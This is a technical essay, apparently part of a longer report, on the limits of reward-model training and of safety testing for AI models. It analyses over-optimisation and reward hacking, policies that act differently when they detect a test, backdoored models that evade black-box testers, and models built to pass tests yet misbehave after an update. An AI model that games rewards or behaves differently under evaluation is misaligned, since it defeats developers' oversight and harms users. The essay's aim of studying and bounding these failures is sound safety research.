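The factor $C$ is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 if the policy produces the same mix as the data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on things that are rare in the data. It can also be written $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The other factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on its own data source.

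In the example, the error is 1 on 1 answer in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, so the root mean squared error is only $\sqrt{1/10{,}000} = 0.01$. A policy that always gives the overrated answer has $w = 10{,}000$ on that answer, so $C = \sqrt{10{,}000^2/10{,}000} = 100$, and the bound on the gap is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The true gap is also 1, since the policy earns a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Tightening the bound therefore requires further assumptions about the errors. Equality holds when the error is proportional to $w$, meaning that the reward model overrates precisely the answers that have become more common, and optimisation pushes the policy towards this case.

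Tang, Chen and He show that $C$ is at most the product of a coefficient for the questions and a coefficient for the answers. When requests to delete files went from 0.1% of tasks to 20%, the coefficient for questions rose to $\sqrt{0.2^2/0.001 + 0.8^2/0.999}$, or about 6.4, which is manageable. The coefficient for answers can be much larger, because the probability ratios of the tokens multiply. Suppose every answer the new policy gives is 30 tokens long, and each token is twice as likely as it was under the old policy. Then $w$ is $2^{30}$, about a billion, and $C$ is about 33,000. The bound is vacuous unless the root mean squared error is below 0.00003. Real errors may well do less damage than the worst case, but the guarantee would then depend on that extra premise.

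### What a developer can measure

The full theorem concerns the objective that developers actually optimise, which is reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. A developer estimates it from $n$ questions with $K$ sampled answers each. The KL part comes from the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ of each sampled answer, and developers often clip this number to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so that rare extreme values do not destabilise training. With confidence $1-\delta$, the estimate differs from the true objective by at most

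$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) \;+\; C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]} \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big|\ell - \ell_\tau\big|,$$

where $\ell_\tau$ is the clipped log-ratio.

The first term is sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 questions, 4 answers each, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 5$ and 95% confidence, it is about 0.033. The last term is the error from clipping. If 1 answer in 10 exceeds the threshold by 2, it is 0.01. Lowering the threshold reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. At this sample size, the best compromise is to clip roughly the most extreme 4% of log-ratios.

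The company knows every quantity in the sampling term, and it can estimate the clipping term from probabilities that its own models compute. It can also try to estimate the part of $C$ that concerns answers, but this is difficult because a few answers with very large ratios can dominate the average, and a sample may miss them all. To estimate the part that concerns questions, the company would need to know what users will ask.

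The root mean squared error is the main obstacle. Tang, Chen and He acknowledge that developers typically cannot observe it from pairwise preferences. If we add 0.2 to the score of every answer to some question, no predicted preference changes, so we cannot detect from the raters' choices that the scores are 0.2 too high. Raters also may not pick what the company wants, which $r^*$ is supposed to represent. Adding evaluation questions doesn't help, since it reduces only the sampling term. Collecting preference data closer to what the current policy produces does help, because it lowers $C$, but this amounts to retraining on new data, which has its own guarantees and problems.

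### How over-optimisation looks in experiments

Over-optimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). Because nobody can query the true reward thousands of times, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then declined. For best-of-$N$ sampling, they fitted the gold reward with the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at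 four times the peak's KL divergence.

DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way at higher KL divergences, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ nats and learns about the rewards from $M$ comparisons can improve on the starting policy by at most

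$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The part with $K$ follows from an inequality in information theory, which says that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The part with $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

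If $p$ is 1%, the data limit the gain to $2.3\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data does not quite double the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula also suggests stopping optimisation at a KL divergence of about 9 nats, because going further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, then tried best-of-$N$ sampling on 128 new questions, with $N$ up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that any $N$ achieved. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The fits still explained about 95–96% of the variation after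 the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

That is convincing evidence of steeply diminishing returns to preference data. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. The number of comparisons also rose with the number of training questions, at 300 comparisons per question, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The study selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. It also used the gold reward to find each peak. A company does not have the gold reward and would need fresh human ratings to find its own peak.

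### Pessimism, and why coverage of the good policy can be enough

If the trouble comes from answers that the data barely cover, a natural remedy is to distrust their high scores. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a guarantee for this remedy when the true reward is linear, meaning that $r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$ for known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta^*$. In a language model, the features could be the activations that feed its last layer.

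The usual method fits the most likely weights and gives the answer with the highest fitted score. In a constructed problem with only four possible answers, this method loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons it uses. For example, raters might compare one poor answer only once, however often they compare the rest. If that answer happens to win, the fit raises its score as far as the permitted range allows. The policy then always gives that answer, and further comparisons of the other answers won't correct the mistake.

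The pessimistic method works as follows:

1. Fit the weights as usual.
2. Form the set of all weights that the data do not rule out at the chosen confidence.
3. Value each policy by the lowest reward that any weights in this set give it.
4. Pick the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In the four-answer problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The proof idea is short. Write $J$ for a policy's true value and $\hat J$ for its pessimistic value. If the set contains the true weights, then $\hat J$ never exceeds $J$. For the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi^*$,

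$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi^*) - \text{(width of the plausible range for } \pi^*).$$

The width on the right concerns only $\pi^*$, so the data need to cover one good policy well, but not the many bad policies that training might otherwise have found. This is a big improvement on the reward-shift bound, where $C$ depends on whatever policy training produces.

The premises are demanding, though. Raters have to choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the true reward has to be among the functions that the learner considers, an assumption known as realisability. If it isn't, the set in step 2 need not contain the truth and the first inequality can fail. The constants can be large too. If rewards can range up to 5 in size instead of 1, the number of comparisons that the theorem requires rises nearly 900-fold. (When one answer is far better, raters almost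 always pick it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.)

Pessimism reduces performance because the company's policy passes over any excellent answer that raters rarely saw. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that, in the worst case, no other method improves on theirs by more than a constant factor, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

Computation is another difficulty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that their algorithm may not be directly applicable to neural networks. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis beyond linear rewards. But Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* that both algorithms have to construct the set of plausible rewards and solve a constrained worst-case problem over it, which is computationally inefficient.

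Chang and colleagues offer a more practical method. During training, the policy often starts from a partial answer in the existing data and completes it, while a KL penalty keeps it near the old policy. They prove that the trained policy does at least as well as any policy the data cover, up to a small error. On a standard summarisation task judged by GPT-4, the method's summaries were preferred to those from the usual reinforcement learning method and from DPO. Because the guarantee is only relative to covered policies, it does not rule out a bad database migration if nothing in the data resembles a good one.

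### Why the KL penalty is weaker than it looks

Most developers rely on the KL penalty alone. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So each answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Return to the overrated answer, and let all the other answers score 0.5, correctly. As the company lowers $\beta$ to get more reward, this happens:

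| $\beta$ | Share of overrated answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Halving the penalty takes the policy from nearly harmless to mostly worthless, while the learned reward improves throughout.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak in general to prevent over-optimisation. Methods without pessimism typically need enough data to cover every policy that training could reach. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) states two versions of this premise, one of which, global coverage, requires that no policy give any answer more than $C_{GC}$ times as often as the starting policy does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100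 tokens. The starting policy gives the least likely of them with a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, so $C_{GC}$ is at least $10^{470}$.

The local version of the premise covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy, but these can still include policies with enormous probability ratios. For example, a policy might give that least likely answer 0.014% of the time and otherwise behave as before. If the answer's original probability is $10^{-470}$, the ratio is about $10^{466}$, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

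*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how bad this can get when rewards have no upper limit. The learned reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

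Suppose a policy gives answers with a learned reward above $t$ a fraction $10/t$ of the time. This raises its average learned reward by about 10 or more. If such answers originally had probability $1/t^2$, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00015 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can therefore get the same increase in reward, or any larger one, with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. If the original probability was $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats however large $t$ is.

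Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed error in the learned reward allows policies with an arbitrarily high learned reward that are no more useful than the starting policy. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This is a guarantee for KL penalties, but the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, as Kwa and colleagues concede.

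The tails can at least be tested. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion weights, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for adversarial strings of tokens with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and these are small models from 2024 or earlier. Capping the reward rules out the infinite version of the failure but not the one in the table, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.

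### Chi-squared penalties

The $\chi^2$ divergence counts the ratio itself, where the KL divergence counts only its logarithm. If the company replaces the KL term in its objective with $\beta\chi^2$, the share of the overrated answer becomes about $1 + 1/(4\beta)$ times its original 0.01%. That is 0.035% at $\beta = 0.10$, 0.06% at 0.05 and 0.093% at 0.03. ($\beta$ does not mean the same strength in the two penalties, so the comparison to make is between linear and exponential growth.)

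Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by changing one line of its objective, and call the result χPO. They prove that χPO has the kind of guarantee pessimism gives, and it doesn't require constructing a set of plausible rewards. The number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the policy χPO is meant to compete with. Their coefficient for a policy $\pi$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ over the policy's own answers, which is the square of Tang, Chen and He's $C$ when the questions stay the same. The coefficient is 10,000 for the policy that always gives the overrated answer, but might be 5 for a good policy that stays close to the data. If the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, competing with the first policy takes 2,000 times as many as competing with the second. The guarantee also ensures that the trained policy is never much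 worse than the starting one. It depends on raters following the Bradley–Terry formula, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee this strong for general preferences.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that optimising a learned reward with a $\chi^2$ penalty can improve the unknown true reward. The reason is again the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the starting policy's outputs, and measure both rewards in standard deviations there. The learned reward is then $\kappa$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\chi^2}$, so the rest of any gain has to come from the true reward:

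$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}}{\kappa}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a learned gain of 2 standard deviations and $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward improves by at least 1 standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 25$, the lower bound falls to $-1.25$ standard deviations, so the policy may be worse than before.

This is probably the most usable of these inequalities. A company could estimate $\kappa$ from careful ratings of the starting policy's outputs, without knowing the errors on the new outputs. But it would also have to estimate $\chi^2$, which has the same problem with rare, enormous ratios as $C$, and measure $\kappa$ on the tasks the assistant will face.

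For long tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. A penalty on individual actions can miss a series of small changes that together lead the policy into quite new situations. They approximate the divergence with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, so the proof does not apply exactly to the practical algorithm. In their test environments for reward hacking, penalising the occupancy measure gave a higher true reward than penalising actions. The $\chi^2$ version often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to $\beta$.

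The $\chi^2$ penalty protects against overrated answers, but it also lowers performance when a high score is correct. Suppose the rare answer that scores 1 really is twice as good as the others. At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy gives that answer 69% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.06% of the time under the $\chi^2$ penalty. Neither penalty depends on whether the answer is overrated.

### Quantilisers

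Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a method whose guarantee holds however wrong the reward model is. A quantiliser starts from a base policy that people have reason to trust, such as one that imitates human work. It ranks the base policy's possible outputs by learned reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

Every output in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other output becomes impossible. So no output is more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, and for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

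$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If the base policy does £0.20 of damage per task on average, a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ does at most £20 per task on average. In the running example, it gives the overrated answer 1% of the time. Best-of-$N$ sampling satisfies the same bound with $N$ in place of $1/q$, because the company can only select an answer that appears among the $N$ samples, and the chance that an answer appears is at most $N$ times its probability under the base policy.

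Keeping the limit on damage low requires limiting optimisation. If rewards are normally distributed and the reward model is accurate, the top 10% of outputs are on average 1.75 standard deviations better than the base policy's mean, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Going from 10% to 0.1% less than doubles the benefit, but raises the limit on damage from £2 to £200. Kwa and colleagues analyse the same operation, keeping only outputs whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, and find that even the benefit can disappear. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, the average true value falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises.

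Quantilisation is attractive for a safety claim because the premise concerns the base policy, whose behaviour people can test, rather than the reward model, whose errors are hard to observe. But the base policy needs extensive testing because the bound multiplies its accident rate by $1/q$. If the base policy causes no serious accident in 10,000 independent trial tasks, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's accident rate is below about 0.03%. For a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$, the upper limit is then about 3%, which is far too high for an assistant with access to a production database.

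If the assistant quantilises each action in a long task separately, the factors multiply. After two actions with $q = 1\%$, a sequence can be 10,000 times as likely as under the base policy. Applying the method once to a complete plan keeps the factor at 100, but the company then has to generate and score hundreds of complete plans in advance, and to know how much harm the base policy would do on tasks of that kind.

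## Can testing establish how a policy will behave outside the tests?

The quantiliser's guarantee rested on a test of its base policy, in which no serious accident in 10,000 trials meant an accident rate below about 0.03%. That limit follows from a short calculation. If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

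$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy passes all $n$ tests, $3/n$ is a 95% upper limit on its failure rate, because a policy with a higher rate would have failed at least once with probability above 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For rare failures, it gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. After a million tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure rate to 0.12%, and the rule of three limits it to 0.0003%.

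Even so, a failure rate of 0.0003% would mean 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the company would need three billion clean tests. It would also need a judge that detects every failure. If an automated judge catches only 30% of them, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $10/n$, and a million apparently clean tests are compatible with 10,000 failures in a billion uses.

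A run of trials without failures is also weak evidence that an equally long run afterward will have none. Suppose that before testing, the company considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ trials without a failure, the probability that the next $n$ will also have none is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, which is about one half for large $n$. The probability is higher if the company assumed at the start that low failure rates were more likely, but then its confidence comes partly from whatever justified that assumption.

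Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), argued that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but another part acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

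This assumes that the uses resemble the tests. If requests to delete files made up 0.1% of the company's million clean tests, only about 1,000 tests involved deletion. In the job where a fifth of requests are for deletions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 200 times higher, at 0.06%, even if the deletions are of the same kind as those tested.

### Forecasting rare failures

An ordinary test records whether one answer was acceptable. But a policy samples its answers, so a question that got a safe answer in the test may get a harmful one later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question,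 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Some of that increase may come from the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 safe answers about 63% of the time. Still, the probability that a question elicits a harmful answer is more informative than a single pass or fail, because it can differ between two questions that both passed.

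Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. In a deployment of $n$ queries, the most dangerous query should have a probability of about $Q(n)$. The forecast goes like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
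2. Convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would include.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. This is equivalent to

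$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $k$. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrank by a factor of $2/3$, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by $2/3$ again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

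In the main experiments, the researchers tested Claude models from 2024 on queries, written by another model, that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test set and deployment, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a low forecast makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

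This is impressive for a forecast based on ten points, but it isn't a guarantee. Extreme value theory describes a limit, and it doesn't ensure that 900 queries come close to that limit. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, and both came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift.

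Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a version of the model that they have altered to give harmful answers more often. If $\pi$ is the original policy, $q$ the altered one, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$P_\pi(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right].$$

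This is the same reweighting as in the reward-shift bound. If the altered model gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of an appearance. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every answer the original can. But a limited sample may miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. It requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

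Their most worrying finding is that rewording a question can greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. For the most dangerous rewording it was 0.28, about two million times higher. A forecast from a random 30% of the reworded questions did predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The method therefore works for new questions from a known source, but a company that tests only its own wording has no such source to sample from.

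### Policies that agree on every test

Suppose a policy fails only when some condition holds, and the condition arises in one test in a million. The chance that 100,000 independent tests all miss it is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. By the rule of three, the company would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once. The company can perhaps accept the risk if the condition is equally rare in use, but the failure is dangerous if the condition is common in use.

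Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, derives from this a limit on every method of estimating risk from a policy's outputs. Take a safe policy and an unsafe one that behave identically unless the condition holds. The condition has probability at most $\varepsilon$ in tests and at least $\delta$ in use, and when it holds, the unsafe policy's expected loss is higher by $L$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws $m$ independent tests and sees only outputs. Then for at least one of the two policies, the average error of the tester's risk estimate is at least

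$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares a safe policy with an unsafe one. If no test meets the condition, both policies produce the same results, so no formula can give the right answer for both. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, 100,000 tests, $\delta = 20\%$ and certain failure under the condition ($L = 1$), the true failure rates attributable to the condition are 0 for the safe policy and 20% for the unsafe one, and the error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

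A good tester would follow up anything suspicious rather than draw tests at random. Srivastava also proves a bound for this kind of testing, $(\varepsilon L/4)(1 - m\varepsilon)$, but with the same numbers it comes to only about 0.00002 percentage points, because the proof uses a family of policies for which the condition is on average as rare in use as in tests. The bound therefore doesn't show that a resourceful tester would overlook a condition that is common in use.

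Srivastava bases that conclusion on cryptography. Under standard but unproven assumptions, a model can misbehave on every input it receives in use, even though no tester with realistic computing power could distinguish it from a safe model by its outputs. The result requires someone who controls those inputs and has secret information that the tester lacks. It therefore raises a serious concern about sabotage but provides little evidence about ordinary accidents of training.

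Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, another preprint, puts the problem in its most general form. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes a policy's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that can respond to signs that a test is under way.
- Two of the possible policies behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

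Therefore, no test of behaviour within that set can determine which of the two policies the developer has, because policies that act alike in every tested interaction produce the same data with the same probabilities. The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional.

The argument applies even to policies that don't deceive anyone. In a toy example from the preprint, a policy must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guard rails, so a policy that steers by the rails passes but fails on bridges without them. Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun had the same structure.

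Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound that helps developers. Let $I$ be the information, in nats, that a policy's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, if both are equally likely. The total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is then at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If the only clue is a signal that is right 60% of the time, $I$ is about 0.02 and the distance is at most 0.20. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the distance is at most 0.86. Realistic tests therefore have provable value. But like the total variation bound for distribution shift, this bound becomes vacuous if a harmless detail, such as a new date, reveals which setting the policy is in.

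### Behaviour after an update

Companies also change their models after testing them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that even testing a model on every possible input cannot guarantee that it will avoid forbidden outputs after an update. Under mild technical conditions, for any non-empty set of forbidden input–output pairs and any non-empty set of update data, there are two models that give the same outputs on every input, none of them forbidden. After one training step on that data, which can be harmless, one model still gives no forbidden outputs and the other gives at least one.

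The reason is that a large network can represent the same function with many different settings of its weights, and a training step changes the function differently depending on the setting. Because all these settings produce the same outputs, testing the outputs cannot show which one the network has. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden outputs that can appear after the step has no upper limit, and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. In experiments on privacy, resistance to harmful requests and honesty, they produced language models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved after a single harmless update.

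Their definition of robustness is very strict. A model counts as robust only if no step size, however large, leads to even one forbidden output, and a large enough step could damage almost any network. The experiments also used models trained specifically to fail in this way. A company that updates its assistant once a month can deal with this problem by repeating the tests after each update. A system that keeps learning between tests is harder to deal with.

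### Undecidability

A broader argument comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever deletes a shared file. Given a program $H$ that touches no files, we could write a new program that runs $H$ and then deletes a shared file. The new program deletes the file exactly when $H$ finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether $H$ finishes, and the same method would work for any other program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

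The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that can compute anything a computer can. It concludes that no procedure can certify the safety of such systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably", where "completely" means that the procedure certifies every safe system.

A developer wants to certify one assistant, which it chooses and can redesign, so it doesn't need a method that decides safety for every program. A checker that never approves an unsafe program but rejects many safe ones would be enough, and Rice's theorem allows such checkers. A trivial one could reject everything, but useful ones approve programs written in a style that makes them easy to check. Any single program is either safe or not, and a proof of which may well exist. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that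 one fixed system can be verified at one moment.

A language model with fixed weights and limits on input and output length also always halts, so questions about its answers are decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita attributes a similar reply to Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose restricting AI systems to designs that always halt. The practical obstacle for a fixed model is the amount of computation, because even at 100 tokens there are far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

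Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that an advanced system would modify itself, so a certificate for the current version would not cover later ones. The preprint proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe, and it has the same gap, because a developer could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. The preprint lists proof-carrying code among the possible containment strategies and gives the loss of generality as its drawback. Whether that loss is acceptable is an engineering question that Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

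The issue arises in practice for an assistant with a terminal, because it can write and run its own programs. No tool can correctly judge every such program, but the company can impose time limits, restrict what the programs can access, and refuse to run any that a cautious checker doesn't approve.

### Predicting the number of mistakes

In the preprint *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) consider undecidability results hard to apply to real models and argue from computational difficulty instead. They treat answering a restricted request as a learning game in which one response from a known class of safe responses is the right one. At each step the learner predicts whether a token belongs to that response, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes the best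 possible learner makes in the worst case.

Computer scientists have shown that, under a widely used assumption about hard problems, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can approximate this number to within a constant factor for every class. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people without full access to the safe responses are unlikely to be able to predict how many mistakes a model will make. They see this as an advantage because attackers would face the same difficulty.

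The hardness result is solid, but its relevance to a real assistant is doubtful. An upper limit on the Littlestone dimension is easy to compute. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so a class of 1,024 responses allows at most 10 mistakes. This limit may be loose, but a loose upper limit can be enough for a safety claim. The dimension also describes an ideal learner, and a language model may make more mistakes. The difficulty of computing the dimension exactly also protects against attackers less than the argument suggests, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works and doesn't have to estimate how many mistakes the model will make.

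### What other evidence can add

The theorems about indistinguishable policies prove that bad policies with good test results exist, but not that training tends to produce them, as Srivastava acknowledges. Training has an inductive bias and would never produce most of the policies that agree with a given set of test results. But the CoinRun policy failed even though nobody built it to, and OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that its existing evaluations had not captured. A developer therefore needs more than test results alone to believe that its model isn't one that tests well and behaves badly elsewhere.

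Evidence from actual use helps most directly. If the company releases the assistant to a few customers and checks every outcome, those outcomes are a sample of real use, so the rule of three applies. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning of how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. A small trial does not cover later changes in what users ask, and it should not be used to find failures that are intolerable even once.

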